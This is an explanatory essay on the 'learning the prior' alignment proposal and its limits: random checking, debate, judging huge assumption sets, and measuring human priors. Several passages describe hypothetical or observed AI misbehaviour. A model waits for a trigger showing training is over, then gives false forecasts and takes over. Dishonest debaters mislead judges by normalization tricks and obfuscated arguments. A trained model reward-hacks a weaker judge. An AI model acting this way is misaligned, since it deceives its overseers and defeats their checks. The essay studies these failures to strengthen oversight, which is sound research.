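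The guarantee also doesn't cover cases that somebody has chosen to make the system fail. People can often make a network mislabel a photo by changing its pixels so slightly that nobody would notice. When a reader asked whether the scheme would prevent this, Christiano said no, because the network would still be imitating human labels in the usual way.

In practice, the cases are never perfectly i.i.d. either, because training comes before use and the world changes in between. A model that wanted to behave differently after training could wait for something that can't have happened during training, such as someone publishing the factors of a particular 617-digit number. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that calling data i.i.d. is always an idealisation, because data don't really come from an abstract source. The idealisation may be close enough for dog photos, but it is much less safe if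 the model might be looking for signs that its training is over.

### Random checks

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Kokotajlo and proposed relying on verifiability instead, which he thought was a clearer goal than making the data i.i.d. Under Christiano's scheme, people can check any of the model's answers by using Z to work out their own. If they check a random sample of answers while the system is in use, they learn how good its answers are on average, without having to assume that the new cases resemble the training cases.

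Rohin Shah asked how this differed from testing a model on held-out cases, as engineers already do. Choosing some live cases at random for checking means that the checked and unchecked cases come from the same source, so the i.i.d. argument applies to them. Hubinger accepted much of this and replied that only the checked and unchecked cases need to come from the same source, while the training cases can come from anywhere. Shah agreed, but added that similar training cases still help because they make the model more likely to do well.

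Hubinger also wanted to let the model justify its answers, so that people could check its reasoning instead of working out every answer themselves. This could save a lot of time when Z is large. But it assumes that an answer is right if its justification convinces people, and Shah was surprised that Hubinger would want to rely on this. Hubinger replied that debate, in which a person judges between two AI systems arguing for rival answers, already relies on a similar assumption. That is true, but random checking would then share any weakness that debate has.

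Shah tested the proposal with a hypothetical epidemic. Suppose D contains the number of new cases on each of the last 14 days, D* covers the next 14, and Z says that cases are growing by about 10 per cent a day. A model gives the forecasts that follow from Z until someone factors the large number. It then predicts a billion cases, everyone stays at home, and the model takes over the world. Tests before release would find nothing wrong. Hubinger's random checks would continue after release, but they could catch the change only if people happened to check a false forecast before acting on it.

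The chance that random checks catch a bad answer depends on how many the model gives. If people check 1 per cent of its answers, they have a 63 per cent chance of checking at least one bad answer if there are 100, but only a 1 per cent chance if there is one. Shah was therefore right that this is ordinary validation, although continuing it during use is a worthwhile improvement because it can detect changes that earlier tests missed. Hubinger himself said that random checks establish only average performance and that a worst-case guarantee would still be necessary. To prevent a mistake they can't undo, people would have to check every answer before acting on it or find other evidence that the model would never make that mistake.

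## Can people judge a set of assumptions too large to read?

A network trained on D may have billions of parameters, and nobody could fit what it has learned onto a few pages. For people to predict as well as the network does, Z has to contain about as much information as the network has learned. Christiano imagined a Z the size of a library, or a text trillions of words long. Reading one trillion words at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 7,600 years. With help, people could perhaps still predict labels from such a Z, but they would find it much harder to judge how probable Z is as a whole.

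### Using one part at a time

Suppose Z is a library about farming and climate, and someone wants to know whether a village will have a poor harvest. With amplification, she splits the question into smaller ones, such as how much rain the village will get and how well its main crop survives drought. AI assistants split these again if necessary, until each can be answered from a single page, and she combines their answers. With debate, one AI system argues that the harvest will be poor and another that it will be good. If one cites a page that predicts little rain, the other can cite a page about the village's new irrigation canal, and she reads both pages before deciding.

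The AI systems still have to find the right pages. Christiano suggested arranging Z in layers, so that each item leads to slightly simpler ones until they are simple enough for a person to read. If a trillion words fill a billion pages, and each layer offers ten options, nine choices are enough to reach any page.

Theory gives some grounds for optimism. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge may need to read very little of a debate. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and her opponent, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s simple operations, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion operations. But the proof assumes that Bob can find any mistake, however well hidden, and that the judge can check one step without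 understanding the others.

Predicting a label comes fairly close to meeting the second condition. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that someone identifying a dog in a photo needs only the parts of Z that describe similar dogs. The probability of Z as a whole, however, depends on every statement in it.

### The probability of the whole

On the simplest reading, Z is true only if every statement in it is true. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.999, the probability that they are all true is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. With 10,000 such statements, it is about one in 22,000. If any statement is certainly false, the probability that Z is true is zero.

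A low probability is not a problem in itself, because the search only compares versions of Z with each other. If two versions differ in a single statement that is unrelated to the rest, people can ignore everything else. But the statements in a useful Z will often be related.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, explained why this matters in notes from 2021, later published as *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). He gave four versions of the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf, differing only in details such as "big" for "large". Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. They are almost sure to be all true or all false, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding "Tomatoes are usually red", also with a probability of 0.9, lowers the probability that all the statements are true to about 0.81, because tomatoes have nothing to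 do with huskies. Someone who treated all five statements as independent would get 0.59.

In a large Z, this mistake could change which version the search selects. Suppose a manual describes huskies in 100 closely related sentences, each with a probability of 0.9. The log prior for these sentences together should be close to ln 0.9, or about −0.1. Treating them as independent gives 100 × ln 0.9, or about −10.5. The error of 10.4 nats is larger than the 9.2 nats by which people preferred the wolf rule to the white-pixel rule, so the search could reject the better manual just because it was thorough. Christiano's alternative, a penalty for moving away from people's original beliefs, has the same difficulty, because to calculate it we need to know how probable people think each combination of statements is.

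Irving's interpolation problem may prevent us from sorting the statements into groups, such as those about huskies and those about tomatoes, and multiplying only between groups. A language model represents sentences as lists of numbers, so we can move from one sentence to another in small steps and turn each intermediate list back into words. A long series of sentences, each closely related to its neighbours, could therefore connect the husky to the unrelated tomato, with no natural place to draw a boundary between groups. One statement could also be related to hundreds of others, so we couldn't assume that each depends on only a few.

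*Notes on Learning the Prior* describes an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that produced series like this. The intermediate sentences were almost always grammatical and were often close in topic to the sentences next to them. But one series went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". A Z that asserted both would have a probability of zero, so each statement in Z may need its own probability. People would then have to judge a large collection of probabilities instead of claims.

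### Small groups of statements

People do form opinions about whole books. Irving thinks they do this by considering a few statements at a time, few enough to work out how the statements are related. He hoped something similar might work for Z. His n-way assumption is that we can compute the probability of Z from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some small n.

Judging pairs of statements is sometimes enough to work out the probability of all of Z. Suppose Z predicts a flood in each of 100 towns along a river, and whether a town floods depends on the towns upstream only through the one just above it. We can then start with the probability that the highest town floods, and multiply by the probability that each lower town floods if the one just above it does. This takes 99 pairs of neighbouring towns, out of 4,950 possible pairs. Irving hoped that a good choice of statements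 could separate the parts of Z in a similar way.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* shows that pairs aren't always enough, using a four-sided die.

| Statements about one roll | Probability of each | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Rolling a 1 makes all the statements in the top row true, but no roll does this for the bottom row. Someone who looks only at single statements and pairs can't tell the rows apart. A dishonest debater could therefore use correct figures to argue that an impossible set of assumptions has a probability of 1/4.

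Larger groups have the same weakness. Suppose each of nine statements says that a different fair coin landed heads, and a tenth says that the number of heads is even. Any nine of these statements have a 1/512 probability of all being true. The ten can't all be true, because nine heads is an odd number. If the tenth statement says "odd" instead, any nine still have a probability of 1/512, but so does the whole set.

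These examples are artificial, and ordinary knowledge may rarely have this structure. But the system would search through a vast number of versions of Z for one with a high score, so it might find the rare cases where the method gives too high a probability. Raising n makes such cases harder to construct, but it greatly increases the number of groups to consider. A Z with 1,000 statements has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

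### Debating the number

Rohin Shah suggested that people could estimate the probability of Z through debate. One debater might say that the probability is 10^−30, with 10^−13 for the first half of Z and 10^−17 for the second half given the first. The other might accept the figure for the first half but put the second at 10^−11, which gives 10^−24 overall. They would then split the second half in two, and keep splitting whichever part they disagreed about until it was a single sentence, such as "A husky is a type of dog." Even if Z had a trillion words, this would take only about 36 splits.

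Irving replied that the person would then be judging only one or two statements, so Shah seemed to be relying on the n-way assumption with n equal to 2. Shah answered that the last disagreement would be about the sentence's probability given everything else in Z. The person couldn't judge this at once, so the debaters would continue, quoting whatever parts of Z were relevant. Shah thought this was no different from any debate where debaters can quote from a large body of material. He asked why debate would work on ordinary questions if it couldn't work here.

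Irving answered that debate may let a judge settle some questions but not others. Neither he nor Shah could say how the rest of this debate would go, and Irving took this as some evidence that no workable version exists. Shah is probably right about the husky sentence, since hardly anything else in Z would affect it. Debate is harder to use for a sentence with many weak connections. If 10,000 other statements each raise its log odds by 0.001, together they multiply its odds by about 22,000, but no debater could show this by quoting a few of them.

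Irving also described a trick he called "lie via normalization". Suppose people ask a system, in 100 separate debates, how likely a volcano's next eruption is to come in each of the next 100 years. The system could answer 5 per cent each time. No single answer is absurd, and a debate that covers a few neighbouring years might not expose the problem. But the answers add up to 500 per cent. A method that worked for the whole of Z would have to detect this, perhaps by sampling years at random. If ten random years averaged 5 per cent, it could estimate the total and lower all the figures.

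Evan Hubinger suggested letting debaters cite what their opponent would have said in a different debate. In an example that Irving took from the economist Tyler Cowen, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A system that recommended both in separate debates would contradict itself, and Hubinger's rule would let an opponent point this out. The rule helps when someone can state the inconsistency briefly, but Hubinger acknowledged that it may not help if the inconsistency is spread over too many answers to show to a person.

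### Safety margins

Shah also worried that, if the n-way assumption is only approximately true, a sufficiently intelligent system might eventually find an argument that exploits the inaccuracy. He suggested that n might have to increase as systems became more capable.

Irving disagreed that a more intelligent AI can always exploit the errors in an approximate assumption. He compared the problem to rounding errors in a computer. If we round 1,000 prices to the nearest cent before adding them up, the total can be wrong by at most $5, no matter how cleverly someone chooses the prices. A large enough safety margin could therefore protect people from the errors in an approximate assumption, as long as they understood how the assumption fails.

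Nobody has such a bound for the n-way assumption, and the die example suggests one may be hard to get. The probabilities of the single statements and pairs allow the probability that all three are true to be anywhere between 0 and 1/4. The scheme uses the logarithm of the prior, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so no finite margin covers this range. Irving would need to show that a useful Z doesn't contain structures like this. He wasn't sure that learning the prior works.

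### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate has another weakness that would affect a large Z. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But neither can find a factor in a reasonable time, so Bob doesn't know which range to challenge. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists the absence of such arguments among the assumptions a developer would need to use debate to show that an AI system is safe.

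*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for Bob to win without finding the flaw. He gives probabilities for Alice's claims, and she has to say which are too high or too low. Suppose Alice makes ten claims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false, and Alice can't reliably point to a serious error in his figures.

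This is promising for a Z with a flaw that nobody can locate, but it again has the problem of joint probabilities. Bob's estimate has to cover every combination of true and false claims. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, and 1,000 claims have about 10^301, so the method allows only a few claims at each step. Another problem is that Bob only needs figures that, on average, Alice can't distinguish from the truth. That stops her from profiting by lying, but the search for Z needs an estimate accurate enough to compare one version of Z with another.

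Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work out when debates of this kind are efficient. In their example, Alice says that most published papers on a subject support a modelling assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers, and she says 66 of them support it. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her. If he checks ten, he has about a 95 per cent chance.

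Now suppose Alice says that 1,000 assumptions are all true. She is wrong if even one is false, and if Bob has no idea which one, he would have to check 950 of them for the same 95 per cent chance of finding it. Li and colleagues measure this difference by an argument's sensitivity, which is 4 when two-thirds of the papers are on Alice's side and 1,000 when every assumption has to be true. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions.

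"Everything in Z is true" is this kind of sensitive claim. Debate about it could still work if Bob usually knew which assumption was false, or if the judge could see more than people's answers. Otherwise, it may be better to build Z so that its predictions depend only on most of it being right, just as a forecaster relies on many separate studies. People could then use Z safely without being sure of all of it. But the search would need to rank versions of Z by something other than the probability that all of Z is true.

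### Debates with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. They then read a short debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve. Hearing both sides seems to have helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but many were still wrong after the debate, and their accuracy was only 7.6 percentage points higher than guessing would have given.

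Weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79, though that fall could be due to chance. Unlike these judges, the models that stand in for people in Christiano's scheme would be trained to imitate them, so the results give more reason to test the imitation carefully than to expect it to fail.

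In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge its answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong, kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 without it, compared with 77.3 when the researchers rewarded the model for answers they knew to be correct.

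However, the critics learned to exploit the judge. In early runs they wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited each criticism to 150 words. They note that this can stop a critic from explaining a point clearly. The limit would be a greater handicap in a debate about Z, where a critic may need to show how a large number of separate statements fit together. Neither experiment tested such a debate, since the debaters argued about one statement or one solution at a time.

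### Text or network

Some of these difficulties depend on what Z is made of. Text is the easiest form to understand, and people can judge each sentence separately. But much of what people and networks have learned is hard to put into words. Beth Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, imagines a blind person who has to label photos of dogs from written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges and shapes by doing calculations on individual pixels. They would be enormously long and very hard to follow.

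A model can represent a Z too long for anyone to write out by producing parts of it on request, such as the billionth word. Irving preferred a model that makes statements with probabilities attached and answers questions about them, such as what "fluffy" means. This solves the storage problem and makes it easier to look things up. But people still see only a few statements at a time, so they are no closer to knowing the probability of Z as a whole.

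Barnes's other option is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. One note might say that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears, and another that the last neuron detects huskies. The blind person could then run the network and use its detections of ears, tails and fluffy coats without working through the pixels. The system could also start its search from a network already trained on D, which should be easier than starting from scratch.

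The notes may be wrong. Because every husky in D stands on snow, a part that detects snow could be labelled "husky detector" and do just as well on D as a part that detects huskies. To catch this, people would have to compare the notes with the structure of the network. If they saw that the "husky detector" responded only to snow, they could give this Z a very low prior. But they can do this only if they understand the network well enough to see what each part responds to.

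Christiano has moved towards this form of Z. He first imagined a Z much bigger than a neural network, with another model representing Z in compressed form. About a year later, he wrote that Z would have to reflect something more like the structure of the ordinary network it was competing with, and he expected it to be about as large as that network's parameters. He worried that this was really hard, and that perhaps in some sense it only restated the original problem. Irving similarly thought Z would probably end up being the network's own parameters.

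This brings the scheme close to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Barnes compares the scheme to Microscope AI, an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. As she describes it, people would train a network, study what it had learned and use that knowledge themselves, without relying on the network's answers. She reports that a team at OpenAI learned a lot about how to distinguish dog breeds by looking at a collection of images that show what networks respond to. The main difference is that Microscope AI extracts something people can understand from a trained network, while learning the prior searches for it directly. Both depend on whether everything useful in a network can be expressed in a form people understand.

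### When familiar concepts disappear

*Eliciting latent knowledge* gives a reason to doubt that people can judge a set of assumptions too large to read. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The paper describes the system's knowledge and a person's knowledge as networks of variables linked by probabilities, and the person's network includes variables such as "diamond" and "robber". Learning the prior would mean searching for changes to the person's network that let people predict the videos as well as the AI system does.

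The search might add useful detail, such as how the camera's electronics work, and keep the variable for the diamond. But it might also find that the best predictions come from a network with no variable for diamonds. People who adopted this network could predict every video but might not be able to tell whether the diamond was still there or whether someone had tampered with the camera. The report compares this to receiving the program that runs our universe and having to work out which parts correspond to ordinary things.

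People might be able to match an AI's model of the world to their own. The report suggests that the right match could be obvious once someone found it, and that finding it might take much less time than discovering the program through science. But people would then be back where they started, looking at a network that predicts well and trying to find out what it knows. ARC, which published the report, describes this matching as the core difficulty. The report considers worst cases and doesn't claim that real networks will be so alien. It says that researchers can recognise some of the structures inside large language models, but that a lot remains unfamiliar.

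If Z did turn out this way, people would struggle both to use Z and to judge its prior. Someone can find it plausible that huskies look like wolves because she knows what wolves are. Given a billion numbers that correspond to nothing she knows, she could judge them only by features such as the length of the shortest program that produces them. Judging them that way would bring back the universal prior, which Christiano wanted people's judgements to improve on.

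## How can the priors people actually have be measured?

Even when people understand a claim well, it can be hard to find out how probable they think it is. Christiano's scheme relies on their judgements for Prior(Z), and those judgements may depend on how people are asked. Statisticians have been collecting experts' priors since the 1960s, and psychologists have found ways to infer people's priors from their choices, without asking them for a number.

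### Asking experts

Few people can describe a whole probability distribution, so statisticians ask for a few points on it. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods. In a common one, the statistician first asks an expert for the median, the value she thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. He then asks for the lower quartile, which has a quarter of the probability below it, and the upper quartile, which has a quarter above it. After she has checked that her answers are consistent, he fits a standard curve to them. He then shows her what the curve implies and lets her change her answers.

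Suppose a relief agency asks an economist how much the price of grain will rise next year. Her median is 4 per cent, and her quartiles are 2 and 7 per cent. A statistician chooses to fit a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has its quartiles 0.674 standard deviations either side of the mean. Her answers aren't symmetrical, so no bell curve fits them exactly. He chooses the one whose median and quartiles have the smallest sum of squared differences from hers, which has a mean of 4.3 per cent and a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. He then tells her that this curve implies a 5 per cent chance of a rise above 10.4 per cent. If she thinks the chance is more like 10 per cent, they try again.

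How accurately people report their priors depends on what they are asked to estimate. When values are heavily skewed, people's estimates of the mean are too close to the median, and few people can estimate a variance at all. Mikkola and colleagues cite an experiment with 103 people in which asking for values, such as quartiles, worked slightly but consistently better than asking for the probability of a given range. Another method is to give an expert 20 chips to divide among several ranges. If she puts three on "8 to 10 per cent", the statistician gives that range a probability of 15 per cent.

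The statistician also chooses the type of curve, and this choice can matter more than the expert's answers. A Cauchy distribution, which has much thicker tails than a normal one, fits the economist's three answers equally well. But the chance of a price rise above 20 per cent is about one in 84,000 under the normal curve and one in 20 under the Cauchy. If such a rise occurred, the Cauchy curve would score over 8 nats better than the normal one, almost as much as the 9.2 nats by which people preferred the wolf rule for huskies. Asking the economist about extreme rises might not settle which curve to use, because people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities.

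Statisticians can reward careful answers with a scoring rule. Suppose an expert is 70 per cent sure of rain, and her penalty is the squared difference between the probability she gives and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. She expects a penalty of 0.21 if she answers 70 per cent, 0.25 if she answers 50 and 0.30 if she answers 100, so she does best by reporting what she believes. This works for forecasts, but the statistician can't calculate the penalty until he learns the outcome. For a page of background assumptions, he may never learn whether they were all true.

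A joint prior, which covers several quantities and the relationships between them, is even harder to elicit. Sometimes the statistician can choose quantities that the expert can consider separately. For two similar drugs, he might ask how effective the first is and then how many times more effective the second is. Otherwise, he may need one number for the spread of each quantity and one for the relationship between each pair, which is 55 numbers for ten quantities and 500,500 for a thousand.

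Mikkola and colleagues call neural networks an extreme case, because a network may have millions of parameters that mean nothing to an expert. One solution is to ask her about things she can observe, such as crop yields, and infer a prior over the parameters from her answers. People might have to judge Z in this way if, as Christiano and Irving came to expect, it resembled the parameters of a network. But two networks could make the same predictions in every case the experts considered and different predictions in others, so the experts' answers wouldn't determine which network they would find more plausible.

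### Chains of learners

Iterated learning can measure a prior without asking anyone for a probability. One person learns from some data, and her answers become the data for the next person, much as languages pass from one generation to another. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved that under certain conditions the answers eventually stop depending on the starting data, and their distribution matches the prior that the learners share.

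Suppose a language has two dialects, A and B. Speakers of A use the short form of a certain word 80 per cent of the time, and speakers of B use it 40 per cent of the time. Each learner hears the word once, decides which dialect the speaker uses, adopts that dialect, and says the word once to the next learner. Every learner has a prior of 0.7 for A. By Bayes' rule, hearing the short form raises the learner's probability for A to 0.56/0.68, or about 0.82, and hearing the long form lowers it to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44.

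She might then sample from her posterior, which means adopting A with a probability of 0.82 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. A learner who hears a speaker of B therefore adopts A with a probability of 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.44, or 0.59. A similar calculation shows that a learner who hears a speaker of A adopts B with a probability of 0.25. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so

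share of A = 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.25) = 0.70

which is the prior. This takes very little time. If the first speaker uses B, the next three learners adopt A with probabilities of 0.59, 0.68 and 0.70. The first speaker influences the chain only once, while the prior influences every learner.

Learners might instead always pick the likelier dialect, which is A after the short form and B after the long one. They would then move from B to A with a probability of 0.4 and from A to B with a probability of 0.2, so the long-run probability of A would be 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. This is close to the prior of 0.7 only by coincidence, and the two can be further apart with other priors.

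| Learners' prior for A | Share of A if learners sample | Share of A if learners pick the likelier dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1 |

If learners pick the more likely dialect, every prior between 1/3 and 3/4 leads to 0.67. A researcher who saw this result and assumed sampling could be badly wrong about the learners' prior.

People seem to do something between sampling from their beliefs and always choosing the likeliest option. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, note that people often choose an option about as frequently as it is correct, but choose the likelier option more often when the rewards are larger. They suggest that people imagine a few responses and pick the most common one, and that they imagine more when the rewards are larger. Someone who gives A a probability of 70 per cent would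 pick it 70 per cent of the time after imagining one response, and 78 per cent of the time after imagining three. A researcher could therefore change where a chain of learners settles by paying them more.

In the earlier experiment with chains of people, every chain ended as a rising straight line. This is good evidence that people favour such lines, but weaker evidence of how strongly, and it doesn't explain why. Griffiths and Kalish include in the prior anything that makes a hypothesis easier to learn, such as the limits of memory. If people draw straight lines partly because they forget the curves, there is no reason to give a machine with a better memory the same preference.

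### Choosing between two options

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from a complicated distribution by moving at random from one value to another. A computer normally decides whether to make each move, but Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, gave this decision to a person. She sees two objects, the current one and a slightly different one, and chooses which is more likely to belong to a category such as giraffes. The object she chooses becomes the current one, and the computer proposes another change.

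The method assumes that the participant chooses each shape in proportion to its probability. If she thinks one shape is three times as probable as another, she should choose it three times out of four. The chain then moves from the less probable shape to the more probable one three times as readily as it moves back, so it spends three times as long at the more probable shape. After enough choices, the share of time the chain spends at each shape equals the probability she gives that shape. The chain also spends little time on shapes that look nothing like a giraffe, whereas a random selection might contain almost nothing else.

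To test this, Sanborn and Griffiths needed people whose expectations they already knew, so they taught 50 people to distinguish ocean fish, which could be any height within a range, from farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve. For different groups, the average farmed fish was 3.66 or 4.72 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. Each person then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. These choices formed three chains, which started from a short, a medium and a tall fish.

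The chains recovered the mean heights well when averaged over each group. They also varied more for people who had learned the wider distributions, but tended to overestimate how wide these were. These results cover only 40 people. Sanborn and Griffiths excluded eight others because their chains never crossed, which suggested that the chains hadn't settled. They excluded two more for other reasons. So the method worked well for most people, but a designer couldn't rely on a short session to reveal a particular person's expectations.

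The estimates may be wide because people misjudge heights, or because they choose less consistently than the method assumes. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for different levels of consistency by raising each probability to a power γ. If γ is 2, someone who thinks one fish is three times as probable as another chooses it nine times out of ten, and the chain settles on the squares of their probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. The most probable height is still correct, but the distribution is too narrow. If γ is below 1, the distribution is too wide.

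Barnes's proposal to have people compare two versions of Z has the same problem, because γ multiplies every log prior and so changes how much evidence it takes to overrule people. In the husky example, it took 15 photos from far away to overcome a preference of 9.2 nats for the wolf rule. If γ is 1/2, the measured preference is 4.6 nats, and eight photos are enough. If γ is 2, it takes 29. Engineers could estimate γ by training people on a known distribution, as with the fish, but how consistent people are might change when they compare theories.

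### Different priors, same answers

A person's answers also depend on how well she can see the evidence and which mistakes she most wants to avoid. Suppose she estimates the length of a stick after a brief glimpse. If her prior and the errors in her vision both follow bell curves, her best estimate is a weighted average of what she saw and what she expected, and the weight on what she saw is

prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

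where the noise is the error in her vision. A prior variance of 4 with a noise variance of 1 gives a weight of 4/5, or 0.8. A prior variance of 8 with a noise variance of 2 gives 8/10, which is also 0.8. Her average answers would be the same in both cases, even though her prior has twice the variance in the second.

A researcher can tell these cases apart by asking her about the same stick repeatedly, because her answers vary more in the case where her vision is less reliable. Their variance is 0.8² × 1, or 0.64, in the first case and 0.8² × 2, or 1.28, in the second. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, prove more generally that, with enough answers and fairly small errors in perception, a researcher can work out how precisely someone perceives each value. If the researcher also knows the person's loss function (how bad they consider errors of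 different sizes), he can work out their prior too.

If an experimenter doesn't know a person's loss function, different priors can produce the same answers. Suppose two people both see the angle of a vertical line twice as precisely as that of a diagonal one. The first thinks all angles equally probable and minimises the square of her error. The second thinks vertical lines four times as probable as diagonal ones and minimises the sixth power of his error, so he cares much more about avoiding large mistakes. By Hahn and colleagues' formula, an experimenter couldn't use their answers at a single low level of noise to tell them apart.

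The solution is usually to vary the noise, for example by showing the lines for different lengths of time. Different combinations of prior and loss function predict different changes in people's errors as the lines become harder to see. The researcher doesn't need to know how much noise each viewing time adds, as long as the amount changes. In simulations, using four levels of noise instead of one often helped more than collecting twice as many answers.

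Hahn and colleagues tested this on an existing experiment in which people saw patterns of lines for 20 milliseconds to one second and then reproduced their angle. With 2,000 answers from a single viewing time, the fits of the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 nats, but the gap could exceed 20 nats when the same number of answers came from two very different viewing times. The best fit to all of the nearly 10,000 answers came from a loss function that penalises large errors very heavily, together with a prior on which all angles are about equally probable.

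That prior matches the angles in the experiment, but vertical and horizontal lines are more common in everyday scenes. People may have quickly adopted a new prior for the task. If so, an experiment can accurately measure the prior people use in it without finding the one they use elsewhere, and a designer who wanted an AI to share people's everyday expectations would copy the wrong prior.

Varying the noise doesn't always work. When people judge how long something lasts, their errors grow in proportion to its duration. If their prior is also lognormal, a common shape, researchers can't separate the prior from the loss function, however many noise levels they test. Hahn and colleagues suggest first getting people used to a different range of durations, so that their prior changes. In a simulation, this made it possible to separate the two.

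In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024) study a similar difficulty in telling what people expect from their wish to save effort. Someone who throws a ball short may think the target is close, or may be tired. If she can see the target clearly, her expectations should matter less, but throwing takes the same effort. In simulations, the researchers could separate priors from the wish to save effort when they varied how clearly people could see.

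More evidence helps here because Hahn and colleagues assume that how bad a mistake is depends only on its size. It didn't help with the farmer and her neighbour earlier, who made the same choices although only one of them expected a drought. The farmer valued grain more in a dry year, so how bad a mistake was for her also depended on whether there was a drought. Varying the evidence can therefore reveal people's priors about the angles of lines, where they have little reason to care which answer is true, but it is much less reliable for hypotheses about droughts or wars.

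### Answers that contradict each other

A more basic problem is that people's answers often break the rules of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as their sixth letter. People gave higher estimates for the words ending in "ing", although every such word has "n" as its sixth letter. Judging a combination of conditions more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

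The fallacy could seriously mislead a search for Z. Adding a claim to a set of assumptions can never make the whole set more probable. But people might find "huskies look like wolves because breeders crossed them with wolves" more plausible than "huskies look like wolves", since it contains an explanation. The search would then favor adding persuasive details, even if they were false and didn't improve any prediction.

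Some psychologists think that people have coherent beliefs and that such errors come from noise in how they report them. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts suggest that people judge a probability by counting cases in memory, with a small chance d of counting each case wrongly. If the true share of cases is p, the average answer is

(1 − d) × p + d × (1 − p)

If d is 0.1, someone whose memory supports a probability of 5 per cent will answer 14 per cent on average, and someone whose memory supports 95 per cent will answer 86 per cent. This fits the common finding that people's estimates tend to avoid the extremes.

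Zhu and colleagues reach the same average answers by a different route. In their model, people imagine a few cases and count them correctly, but then hedge. Suppose someone at a fair wonders whether she can hit a coconut and knock it off its stand. She imagines one throw, and it succeeds. It would be rash to conclude that success is certain, so she adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 2/3. In general, her estimate is

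(successes + β) / (cases + 2β)

where β is the strength of the hedge, 1 in this example. With eight imagined cases and a β of 1, the average answer is the same as in Costello and Watts's model with a d of 0.1. The models differ about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the coconut falls if she hits it. In two new experiments, the hedging model predicted people's average judgements better. Which model best fitted the spread of individuals' answers depended on how many imagined cases the researchers assumed.

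In both models, a person can commit the conjunction fallacy by chance. Suppose someone's experience supports a 60 per cent chance of hitting the coconut and a 50 per cent chance of hitting it and knocking it off. She imagines a new throw for each question. She misses in the first 40 per cent of the time and succeeds in the second 50 per cent of the time, so 20 per cent of the time she will rate the combination more probable. If she answered both questions many times, her average answers would be in the right order. But averaging wouldn't correct the estimates of words ending in "ing", which Zhu and colleagues explain by the fact that "ing" makes it easier to think of examples.

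If the noise models are right, engineers could sometimes undo the distortion. With a d of 0.1, they would subtract 0.1 from an average answer of 14 per cent and divide by 0.8, to get 5 per cent. This wouldn't work for very improbable assumptions. Someone whose beliefs supported a probability of one in a thousand would answer 10.08 per cent on average, and someone whose beliefs supported one in a million would answer 10.00008 per cent. These beliefs differ by 6.9 nats, but detecting the difference would take an enormous number of answers.

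*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) offers a similar explanation for why people making decisions tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. It supposes that the brain represents each probability with some noise and combines it with a prior about which probabilities are common. To produce the observed pattern, the brain has to represent probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely than those in the middle. On this account too, people's decisions reflect a distorted version of an underlying probability.

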